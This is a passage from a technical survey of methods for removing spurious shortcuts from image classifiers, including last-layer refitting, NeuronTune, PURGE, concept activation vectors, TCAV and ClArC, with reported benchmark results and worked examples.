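An annotator with only a rough idea of the artifact can evidently still provide useful labels, if the labels are closely related to it. In another CelebA experiment, the team replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

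Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which means 4,795 labels for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA. It also needs group labels for the validation set, which developers hold out from training and use to choose settings.

### Refitting only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which takes much less compute and needs group labels only on the validation set. DFR treats a trained classifier as two parts. The feature extractor turns an image $x$ into a list of activations $e(x)$, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these activations. DFR keeps the extractor frozen, discards the last layer and fits a new one.

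To fit it, the program collects held-out images with group labels. It keeps all images from the smallest group and draws the same number from each of the others, so that the artifact no longer predicts the class. For two classes, with $y$ equal to 1 or −1, it then chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top e(x_i) + b)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

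The first term is the loss of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero, which helps because there are often more activations than images. The program repeats the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights. The developer only has to choose $\lambda$. The extractor processes each image only once, so even a dataset of 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

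The next table gives the test accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022, when Group DRO was among the strongest methods on these benchmarks.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

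DFR roughly matched Group DRO without any group labels on the training images. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so the fall from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds includes the intended loss from giving up the shortcut as well as any unintended loss. Ordinary training on Waterbirds scored 74.9% on the worst group here but 60.0% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, so a method's gain is meaningful only against the baseline from the same study.

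Waterbirds also favours DFR in a way that real data might not. Sagawa and colleagues set aside a fifth of the available images, about 1,200, for validation, and in these they placed each kind of bird equally often on land and water. The validation set therefore has about 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. DFR fits its last layer on these images, whereas Group DRO uses them only to choose settings. A validation set drawn at random from biased data would contain far fewer counterexamples, and DFR's balanced subset can never be larger than the size of the smallest group multiplied by the number of groups. CelebA is more realistic in this respect, since blond men make up only about 1% of the data, and DFR did slightly worse than Group DRO on it.

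### Where the valid features come from

If a new last layer can correct the errors, the frozen activations must already contain the information needed to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ordinary training learns the valid features but the last layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones.

They also tested this without refitting anything. A network trained on Waterbirds-style images with a 95% correlation between bird and background got 73.8% accuracy on the worst group, but 93.7% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. A network trained only on birds against grey got 95.5%. With no counterexamples in training, accuracy was 94% on grey backgrounds but 38.4% on the worst group of the ordinary test images. They found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which helps explain why a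 linear layer can reduce the effect of the background without losing the bird.

All these networks had first been trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs that includes birds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured how much this pretraining contributed. When they fitted only a last layer on the balanced validation images, without training the extractor on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 88.2%. Training the extractor on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. With a larger network and a larger version of ImageNet, accuracy was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. A network starting from random weights did not reach competitive accuracy. Most of DFR's success on Waterbirds therefore comes from features learned before training on Waterbirds, so it is weak evidence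 about what a network learns from biased data.

On CelebA, training on the biased data improved the features. The best result after this training was 92.2%, although one large pretrained network reached 88.3% without it.

Experiments with artificial images rule out pretraining as the only explanation, because the networks started from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a picture of a 0 or 1 above a picture of the object to classify, which was a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top picture agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network with a refitted last layer recognised the bottom picture almost as well as one trained without the shortcut.

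When the top and bottom pictures agreed perfectly in training, the original networks relied entirely on the top picture and scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting still gave high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. High accuracy after refitting doesn't necessarily show that a network had learned about the bottom pictures, because features learned for one kind of picture can be useful for another. As a control, the team trained a network on the top digits alone and refitted its last layer to classify the bottom pictures. It scored 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The networks trained on stacked pictures with perfect agreement were clearly better than this control on digits, with 99%. They did only about as well as the control on clothes and on cars and trucks, so there is no sign that they had learned anything specific about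 the valid object in those cases.

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a less favourable case, a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent. The network quickly learns the spurious feature, while its response to the valid one hardly changes from its random starting point. A new last layer would therefore have little valid signal to use. This theoretical result doesn't contradict the Waterbirds findings, because it concerns a simplified network without pretraining, but it shows that their explanation cannot hold for every classifier.

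Refitting can also be too weak when the valid features are present. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the last layer on images with altered textures, whereas training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%. Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting often brought little improvement on chest X-rays where most patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. They suggest that the last layer already weighted the features correctly. Last-layer fine-tuning can also fail on a strong planted artifact.

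Within these limits, the comparison with Group DRO supports focusing on the last layer. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After the last layer was refitted, ordinary training reached 91.1% and Group DRO 90.0%. Group DRO's use of labels for all the training images had improved how the network weighted its features, but not the features themselves.

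DFR also leaves the artifact in the network. A linear classifier could predict the background from the activations of an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, with 91.4% accuracy on the worst group. DFR doesn't change those activations, so a developer who later fits another last layer on biased data could bring the shortcut back.

### Replacing the group labels

Several methods use the network's mistakes to infer which images contradict the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network normally, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) refits the last layer on held-out training images, with more weight on those with a high loss. Neither needs group labels for fitting, but both normally use a validation set with group labels to choose settings.

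Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, also avoid group labels when choosing settings. Their method passes held-out images through the trained network and examines each activation $i$ in the layer before the last. For each class $y$, it computes

$$\delta_i^y = \operatorname{median}(\text{activation } i \mid \text{wrong}) - \operatorname{median}(\text{activation } i \mid \text{correct})$$

A positive score means that the activation is typically stronger when the network misclassifies an image of that class. In the plaster example, an activation for plasters would be strong in melanomas that the network classifies as benign. If an activation has a positive score for any class, NeuronTune sets it to zero. It then refits the last layer on batches with the same number of images from each class. It repeats these steps and selects the version with the largest sum of absolute scores, on the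 assumption that a clear difference between biased and unbiased activations indicates a more robust network.

The comparison below comes from Zheng and colleagues. "Half validation" means that a method used half of the validation images to fit the last layer.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds: worst / average | CelebA: worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% |
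| AFR | Validation | 90.4% / 94.2% | 82.0% / 91.3% |
| DFR, half validation | Validation | 92.4% / 94.9% | 87.0% / 92.6% |
| NeuronTune | None | 92.2% / 94.4% | 83.1% / 92.0% |
| NeuronTune, half validation | None | 92.5% / 94.5% | 87.3% / 90.3% |

NeuronTune nearly matches DFR without group labels, but it depends heavily on the held-out images. When Zheng and colleagues used only training images, worst-group accuracy dropped to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA, probably because a network that has memorised its training images makes few informative mistakes on them. The Waterbirds validation set was also balanced using group labels, so NeuronTune benefits from those labels indirectly even though it never reads them. CelebA is again the more convincing test, and the version that fits on training images is about four points behind DFR there.

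Suppressing activations contributes to the result. With class balancing alone, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.2% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 53.9% on CelebA. However, an activation can be strong in misclassified images for reasons unrelated to an artifact. It might respond to an unusual but valid form of a lesion, and setting it to zero would then remove useful information. As with ALIGN's automatic masks, no person has judged which features are valid.

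### Partitions for vision-language models

Large vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and they may report an object because similar scenes usually contain one. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the use of groups to this problem. Its method, PURGE, sorts examples into a "retain" set, whose answers the model should keep, and a "forget" set, whose answers it should stop giving. This is model revision, despite the word "unlearning", because the method aims to remove a shortcut.

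The partitions do rely on annotations, although models supply some of them. PURGE has three versions:

- PURGE-D uses object masks to cut each picture in two. The object alone goes into the retain set and the background alone into the forget set.
- PURGE-H compares the model's answers with annotations of which objects are present. It retains correct answers and forgets wrong ones, and it also tests the model on pictures with the object removed.
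- PURGE-M forms four groups from the presence of the object and of a background cue. A language model suggests likely cues, and a detector scores each picture for them. The method retains pictures with the object but not the cue, and forgets pictures with the cue but not the object.

PURGE-M trains on the two groups that contradict the shortcut and reserves the other two for evaluation. It still requires labels for which samples contain the object, but automatic scores replace the sample-level labels for the artifact.

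In the most successful variant, the loss on the retain set is ordinary cross-entropy. For an unwanted answer in the forget set, the loss is proportional to

$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta}{P_{\theta_0}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the revised model gives to the answer, $P_{\theta_0}$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the penalty changes. As $P_\theta$ approaches zero, the penalty levels off at zero. Simply minimising $\log P_\theta$ would keep rewarding further reductions without limit, which can damage the rest of the model.

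The team also tested PURGE on Waterbirds with CLIP, a general model of images and text. Before revision, CLIP had an average accuracy of 90.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 44.9%. PURGE-M reached 90.9% on average and 79.6% on the worst group, compared with 83.3% and 73.7% for Group DRO. Ordinary fine-tuning on data the team derived from Waterbirds achieved 77.1% on the worst group but averaged 81.3%, so PURGE-M improved on this control mainly in average accuracy.

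For LLaVA-1.6-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, PURGE-M raised worst-group accuracy from 32.0% to 60.1% on test images grouped in the same way as the training data. The team also compared individual answers before and after revision to check for new errors. On 2,400 questions from MM-SpuBench, a benchmark for spurious correlations, the revision corrected 464 wrong answers and made 18 correct ones wrong. On 4,000 POPE questions about whether objects are present, it corrected 940 and made 12 wrong. Counting new errors is more informative than comparing averages, where gains can offset losses. The size of the gain on MM-SpuBench is less certain, because the paper reports an accuracy of 78.3% in this check and 71.9% elsewhere for what appears to be the same revised model.

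## Representing a bias as a direction inside the network

A brightness shift can be described as a direction of change across the whole image, even though a mask cannot isolate it. A bias can also be a direction in a layer's activations. If adding a plaster to a picture shifts the activations in roughly the same way each time, that shift is a direction, and a developer can measure or change the network's response to it. Estimating the direction takes only sample-level labels, so it needs no more annotation than retraining by group and also works for artifacts that have no specific location.

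### Fitting a direction to labelled images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) as a way to examine trained networks. A developer computes one as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as a plaster, and images that don't.
2. Pass both sets through the trained network and record the activations $a$ at a chosen layer.
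3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. It computes $v \cdot a + b$ and predicts "plaster" if the result is positive.
4. Scale the weight vector $v$ to length one and use it as the CAV.

The boundary between the two predictions is a flat surface in the space of activations. The CAV is perpendicular to this surface and points towards the side with the plasters. The network does not change, and the concept does not have to be one of its classes. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed very few examples. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, they found that arms influenced a network's recognition of dumbbells more than the other concepts they tested did.

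The choice of comparison images affects the CAV. If nearly all images with a plaster show benign moles and the other images show both benign and malignant ones, a classifier can partly separate the two sets by differences in the moles. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) avoid this by computing each CAV within the class that contains the artifact, for example by comparing benign images with and without plasters.

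The developer also has to choose a layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers recognised colours well at every layer, but recognised objects and people more accurately in later layers. Each filter in a layer produces a map with one activation per position. Kim and colleagues join all the maps into one vector. Dreyer and colleagues keep only the largest value from each map, so their CAV has one entry per filter and does not depend on where the artifact appears.

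### Testing whether the network uses the direction

A CAV shows that a layer's activations carry information about the artifact, but the later layers may ignore it. To find out, Kim and colleagues measure how a class score changes when the activations move slightly along the CAV. If $f_k(a)$ is the score that the later layers give to class $k$, the sensitivity for image $x$ is

$$S_k(x) = \nabla_a f_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

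A positive value means that a little more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score, named after "testing with CAVs", is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of images}}$$

Kim and colleagues compute the TCAV score over the images of class $k$, while Dreyer and colleagues use the images that contain the artifact. A score near 1 means that a small step along the CAV raises the network's output for class $k$ on almost every image, and a score near 0 means that the step lowers it on almost every image. If the concept has no consistent influence, the step raises the output for about half of the images and lowers it for the others, which gives a score of about 0.5.

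Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, and its score can be far from 0.5 by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random comparison images. They accept a concept only if a statistical test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one network, the concept "dotted" failed this test despite having received a high score for zebras at one layer.

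Kim et al. checked TCAV scores against a separate measure of what networks relied on. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which the captions were wrong at different rates. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions, which showed how much it relied on the objects themselves. Every network relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, but this varied between networks for cucumbers. TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. By contrast, when 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

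Because TCAV counts only signs, it can miss large changes in sensitivity. When Dreyer and colleagues tested one revision of a skin classifier, the average size of the sensitivity to the artifact fell by 78%, but the TCAV score fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. A score of 0.5 can also occur when effects are strong but differ in sign between images. If a revision removed all sensitivity, $S_k(x)$ would be zero for every image and the score would be 0, not 0.5. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also report the average absolute sensitivity.

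TCAV can reveal an error but does not correct it. Kim and colleagues examined a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. The TCAV score showed that its "mild" grade responded to a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a later stage. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight.

### Adding or removing the artifact direction

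Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) uses a CAV to make such a correction. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced it. Their title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Their method changes the activations at the chosen layer according to

$$a' = a + \gamma h$$

where $h$ is the CAV and $\gamma$ sets how far to move. The value of $\gamma$ differs from image to image, because the method moves every image to the same position along $h$. If $h$ has length one and $z$ is the average activation vector of some reference images, then $\gamma = h \cdot (z - a)$. This replaces the component of $a$ along $h$ with that of the reference images and leaves all perpendicular components unchanged.

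Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to clean images, using images with the artifact as the reference. Suppose a layer has two activations, $h = (0.6, 0.8)$, and images with a plaster have an average position of 7 along $h$. A clean image with activations $(2, 1)$ has position $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. To move it to 7, the method sets $\gamma = 5$ and changes the activations to $(2, 1) + 5h = (5, 5)$. It does this to a random share of the images from every class while fine-tuning the later layers. The artifact direction then no longer predicts the label, so the later layers can reduce their errors by relying on other features. The earlier layers stay frozen, because $h$ would no longer represent the artifact if they changed.

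A-ClArC in effect creates counterexamples to the shortcut, which is useful when a group is empty. For example, the ISIC skin images contain no malignant lesions with coloured patches, so Group DRO cannot give that group more weight and DFR cannot draw a balanced sample that includes it. A-ClArC can estimate the patch direction from benign images and add it to the activations of malignant ones. How realistic the resulting activations are depends on how well the direction represents the patch. The method also assumes that a patch shifts the activations in the same way beside a melanoma as beside a harmless mole.

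Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) uses clean images as the reference and removes the artifact. If clean images have an average position of 2, an image with activations $(5, 5)$ gets $\gamma = -5$ and returns to $(2, 1)$. The developer inserts this calculation as an extra layer, which stays in place when the network is in use, and does not have to train anything. If only a linear layer with weights $w$ follows, the correction is equivalent to replacing them with

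$$w' = (I - hh^\top)\,w$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and adjusting the constant term. This deletes the part of the weights that points along the artifact direction.

Removing the direction is safe only if the network encodes everything else at right angles to it, which Anders and colleagues describe as a strong assumption. If it holds, clean images all have about the same position along $h$ and hardly change. If a valid feature also varies along $h$, P-ClArC erases that variation too. It can also add some of the artifact direction to images whose position is below the clean average, because it moves them up to that average. Anders and colleagues describe the method as suppression rather than true unlearning, since the later layers cannot adapt.

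### What the ClArC experiment found

Anders and colleagues ran their main test of A-ClArC with CAVs on VGG-16, a standard network trained on ImageNet. They had found suspicious groups of images by clustering heatmaps and inspecting the clusters. They tested four artifacts: a jigsaw pattern laid over photographs of puzzles, a grey border around mountain bikes, a coloured pattern on ocarinas (a kind of flute), and mannequin heads above stoles. For each artifact, they computed CAVs at the input and at two layers inside the network.

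The team fine-tuned the network for ten passes through the images of 100 classes. With 50% probability, they mixed the CAV in equal parts with the original activations. They fine-tuned a control network the same way but without the CAV. Both networks were equally accurate on ordinary validation images. When the team added the CAV to the activations of every validation image, the control lost much more accuracy than the revised network for all four artifacts. At the best layer for each artifact, the revised network performed almost as well as it did without the added CAV.

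The best layer appeared to depend on how complex the artifact was. The input worked best for the jigsaw pattern, which is a fixed arrangement of pixels, while the deepest of the three layers worked best for mannequin heads, which vary in appearance.

This test is partly circular because it uses the same CAV as training. A network could learn to ignore a direction that has little to do with mannequin heads and still get an excellent result. Anders and colleagues recognised this and compared heatmaps before and after revision. Attribution to the jigsaw pattern, the border and the mannequin head decreased, but attribution to the ocarina pattern did not decrease across the whole pattern. They suggest that the CAV did not represent this pattern adequately, either because the pattern varied too much or because the example images did not show it precisely enough.

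Another experiment avoided the circularity by pasting the artifacts themselves into the images, for both fine-tuning and testing. The jigsaw pattern made the control's accuracy collapse, while the revised network kept about 50%. Fine-tuning also clearly helped against Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, and slightly against mannequin heads. It made little difference for small watermarks, which had barely affected the network before fine-tuning. These results support training on artificial counterexamples, but they don't test whether a CAV can replace the real artifact.

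### Why the best separating direction can be wrong

A linear classifier looks for the direction that best distinguishes images with the artifact from images without it. ClArC needs the direction in which the artifact moves the activations, which can be different. Suppose a layer has two activations and an image produces

$$a = t\,(1, 0) + \varepsilon\,(1, 1)$$

where $t$ is 1 if the image contains a plaster and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that has nothing to do with plasters. Adding a plaster always moves the activations by $(1, 0)$, so this is the true direction. The noise changes both activations equally. The table shows four images.

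| Plaster $t$ | Noise $\varepsilon$ | Activations | Position along (1, 0) | Position along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |

Along the true direction, the two kinds of image overlap. The weights $(1, -1)$ separate them perfectly, because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly $t$. But these weights point 45 degrees away from the true direction. The second weight helps detect plasters even though a plaster never changes the second activation.

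The covariance between the activations and the label recovers the true direction:

$$\operatorname{cov}(a, t) = \operatorname{var}(t)\,(1, 0) + \operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, t)\,(1, 1) = \operatorname{var}(t)\,(1, 0)$$

The second term is zero because the noise is unrelated to plasters. With yes-or-no labels, this direction is the average activation of images with the artifact minus the average activation of images without it. In the table, the averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. A least-squares classifier instead multiplies the covariance by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the activations' own covariance matrix. This cancels the noise but also rotates the result away from the artifact direction.

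A revision based on the wrong direction can fail completely. Suppose the next layer adds the two activations to get its score for "benign". A plaster then raises the score by 1. A step along $(1, -1)$ does not change the score, so a test with this CAV would find no sensitivity to plasters. P-ClArC would turn the plaster's shift of $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$, which still raises the score by 1. A-ClArC would not push this layer to change either, because the direction it adds already has no effect on the score.

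The CAV can also falsely indicate a shortcut. If the next layer uses only the second activation, plasters have no effect on that layer, but the layer is still sensitive to the CAV $(1, -1)$. A developer relying on this CAV would try to correct a network that had no shortcut.

With $h = (1, 0)$, P-ClArC removes the plaster's effect in both cases. It also removes the noise $\varepsilon$ from the first activation, which would be a loss if $\varepsilon$ represented a valid feature of the lesion. A correct direction can therefore overlap with valid knowledge.

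Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's weights a filter-CAV and the covariance direction a pattern-CAV. Dreyer and colleagues use the name signal-CAV for the latter. The distinction comes from brain imaging, where researchers had found that the weights of linear classifiers reflect unrelated signals as well as the one of interest. A filter predicts the label from the activations, whereas a pattern predicts the activations from the label:

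$$\text{filter: } \min_{h,b}\sum_i \big(t_i - h \cdot a_i - b\big)^2 \qquad\quad \text{pattern: } \min_{h,b}\sum_i \lVert a_i - t_i h - b\rVert^2$$

Pahde and colleagues usually penalize large weights in the filter, and the developer has to choose how strong the penalty is. Computing the pattern doesn't require this choice.

Differences in scale between activations also distort filters. If one activation takes values a thousand times larger than the others, a plaster's effect on it is also a thousand times larger, so this activation should dominate the direction. But a classifier can get the same contribution from it with a weight a thousand times smaller. Pahde and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional simulation, where the filter deviated from the true direction and the pattern did not. Rescaling the activations first reduces the problem, but they note that developers commonly skip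 this step.

### Measuring how well a CAV matches the artifact

Whether real networks behave like the two-dimensional example is an empirical question. Dreyer and colleagues answered it with artifacts that they could add to any image:

- In skin images, they hid a text message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, which is barely visible to people.
- In X-rays of children's hands, they increased the brightness.
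- In ImageNet photographs, they inserted a timestamp.

Each artifact occurred in only one class during training, so that the networks would learn it as a shortcut. The team then passed each test image $x$ through the network with and without the artifact and recorded the difference $\Delta a(x)$ in activations. Their measure of overall alignment is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the average difference:

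$$\bar{s} = \frac{h \cdot \overline{\Delta a}}{\lVert h\rVert\;\lVert \overline{\Delta a}\rVert}$$

An alignment of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. On VGG-16, covariance-based CAVs had an overall alignment above 0.9, which is an angle of less than 26 degrees. The regression-based CAVs were below 0.6, or more than 53 degrees, which is further off than the direction in the worked example. These were computed with ridge, lasso and logistic regression, and with support vector machines (SVMs), which seek the widest gap between the two sets. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, two other common image networks, gave similar results.

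Alignment was lower when the team compared the CAV with the change in each image separately and averaged the results, but the covariance method still often scored twice as high as the others. Some images hardly changed when the team added the artifact, such as when a black timestamp fell on a dark background. A single direction can describe a timestamp's typical effect better than its effect on each image.

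Pahde and colleagues extended the comparison to all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, using skin images with timestamps, brightened hand X-rays and artificial pictures of birds. The pattern-CAV was better aligned than the SVM at every layer on all three datasets, while the SVM was better at separating images with and without the concept. Rescaling the activations improved the SVM's alignment at the last convolutional layer, but the pattern-CAV was still better aligned. They also identified the image regions that most strongly activated the neurons corresponding to each vector's largest entries. For the pattern-CAV, these regions showed the timestamp, whereas several of the SVM's neurons responded to unrelated features.

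The experiments with inserted artifacts favour the covariance method, though. If a program adds a timestamp to randomly chosen images of one class, the images with and without it are otherwise alike on average. The difference between their average activations then estimates the average effect of a timestamp, which the alignment measure uses as ground truth. With enough images, the covariance method is almost guaranteed a high score. The results show that common classifiers can miss the artifact direction badly under these favourable conditions, but they don't show how well the covariance method works when real artifacts occur together with other features.

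### Similar heatmaps from different directions

A developer who cannot insert the artifact can check the CAV by computing a heatmap for the value $a \cdot h$ instead of a class score. This heatmap shows which pixels determine an image's position along the CAV. Dreyer and colleagues computed these heatmaps for covariance-based, ridge and SVM directions on VGG-16. The heatmaps from every method highlighted all three inserted artifacts, and the team saw no difference between the methods, even though the directions differed greatly in alignment.

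The two-dimensional example suggests why. An image's position along $(1, -1)$ is exactly $t$, so a good heatmap for this direction would highlight only the plaster. Its position along the true direction is $t + \varepsilon$, so a heatmap for that direction could also include the source of the noise. These heatmaps show what a direction detects, and a direction can detect the plaster well even if it differs from the true direction. They may therefore be useful as automatically produced masks even when the same CAV would be a poor choice for changing activations.

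The heatmaps did differ on CelebA portraits, where visible collars correlate with non-blond hair. The covariance-based heatmaps marked the collars most precisely, while those from ridge regression and SVMs sometimes included parts of the background. A heatmap that misses the artifact thus suggests a misaligned direction, but one that highlights it does not guarantee alignment. In the team's later corrections, the covariance-based directions also gave the highest accuracy on biased test images.

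### Directions built from correlated features

The covariance method recovers the true direction only if everything else in the images is unrelated to the artifact. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is on average 0.5 higher in images with a plaster, perhaps because it measures how regular the lesion is and plasters tend to occur beside regular lesions. The difference between the averages is then $(1.5, 0.5)$, which is 18 degrees away from the true direction. More images would not correct this error, because the averages correctly describe a biased collection. Nauta and colleagues suspected such a link between coloured patches and lesions that are easy to recognise as harmless. Computing the CAV only from benign images would not remove that link.

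In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied how much CAVs depend on such correlated features. They used ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet network, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses. For each kind, they trained a probe, which is a classifier on the network's activations, using 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then searched images without the object for 50 that the probe wrongly classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the object. The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained without any images labelled as containing a horse.

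Nevertheless, when the team tested these false-positive CAVs on images with and without the real object, their average accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The false-positive and standard directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. The CAVs for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44. Computer-generated images that strongly activated the standard "car" direction included vegetation and pieces of road, which became less prominent when the team subtracted the part of the "car" CAV shared with its false-positive counterpart.

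Some of the overlap may come from features of the object itself. A probe for cars could wrongly accept vans, which share wheels and windscreens with cars, and a second probe trained on those vans would then learn features that belong to cars. The experiment shows that high accuracy does not require examples of the intended object, but it can't determine exactly how much of the overlap comes from background features and how much from object features.

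To measure reliance on the background more directly, the team replaced everything around the object with a random scene and called the resulting accuracy "hard accuracy". The comparison includes segmentation-CAVs, which they trained with object masks to respond at the positions where the object appears. Mixed CAVs average a classifier direction and a segmentation direction. In the version with shared weights, a CAV gives each filter the same weight at every position in the image.

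| Type of CAV | Annotation | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy | Normal, shared weights | Hard, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labels | 82.9% | 55.1% | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Pattern | Labels | 80.4% | 53.5% | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| Segmentation | Masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| Mixed | Labels and masks | 83.1% | 57.1% | 84.8% | 58.6% |

With random backgrounds, both label-based methods performed close to chance, and the pattern-CAV did slightly worse than the classifier. This can be reconciled with the alignment experiments, which used inserted artifacts that had no particular relation to the rest of the image, whereas real cars usually appear on roads. Averaging prevents unrelated noise from rotating the direction, but it includes every feature that accompanies the concept. In addition, hard accuracy measures detection, and a well-aligned direction is not necessarily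 the best one for that. Random backgrounds also produce unnatural images, which could confuse any probe.

The two methods that use masks raised hard accuracy by 1.5 to 3.9 points over the classifier. On ordinary images, segmentation-CAVs were much less accurate than the classifier, but mixed CAVs lost no accuracy. Masks let the probe distinguish the object from its usual surroundings, which yes-or-no labels cannot do when the two nearly always occur together. Like attribution penalties, masks work only for concepts that occupy a definite region. Sharing weights across positions needs no extra annotation and raised hard accuracy for every method in the table.

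When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the training set from 10 to 250 labelled images of each kind, classifier probes kept getting more accurate, while pattern-CAVs were accurate early and then stopped improving. If 99 of 100 images with a car also show a road, the one exception barely changes an average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it. The researchers therefore recommend pattern-CAVs when examples are scarce and classifiers when they are plentiful. They add that pattern-CAVs may suit removing biases because they capture everything correlated with the concept. This could also be a drawback, since the correlated features may include valid ones.

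Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide for choosing a layer. The team tested a "dog" direction on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. At the layer they mainly studied, moving along the direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes about 50% of the time. At several late layers, dog breeds did not stand out. Linear probes usually become more accurate in later layers, so a developer who picked the layer with the most accurate probe could end up with a direction that has little to do with how the network recognises dogs.

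Developers can sometimes add the artifact to existing images, as Nauta and colleagues did by pasting coloured patches beside lesions. The average change in activations then measures the artifact's effect with the rest of each image held constant. A developer could check a CAV more directly by comparing it with this change, or use the change itself as the direction. Brightening a sample of X-rays requires no annotation beyond the size of the shift. Making realistic copies of plasters and other objects usually requires a few masks, but far fewer than an attribution penalty, which needs one for every image it corrects.

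## The cycle of finding, annotating, correcting and retesting

A developer can label an artifact, outline it or fit a direction to it only after noticing it. After a correction, the developer also has to check whether the network still uses the shortcut and whether it has others. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, joined these tasks into a loop for trained image classifiers:

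1. Search the network's explanations and internal features for signs of a shortcut.
2. Label images that contain the artifact, fit a CAV to them, and use the CAV to produce masks.
3. Correct the network, either with the masks (RRR or CDEP) or with the CAV (A-ClArC or P-ClArC).
4. Measure artifact relevance and the accuracy on original and biased test images.
5. Search again, and stop when nothing suspicious turns up.

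Explanatory interactive learning already combined finding shortcuts with correcting them, but a person had to review explanations one image at a time. Pahde and colleagues used programs to sort the explanations and draw the masks, though a person still has to decide whether a feature is spurious.

### Grouping explanations with SpRAy

One of the two search methods is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it to avoid inspecting thousands of heatmaps by hand. If a network recognises some images by the lesion and others by a plaster, the two kinds of image should produce different heatmaps. SpRAy looks for such groups as follows:

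1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes it more reliable.
3. Compute how similar each pair of heatmaps is.
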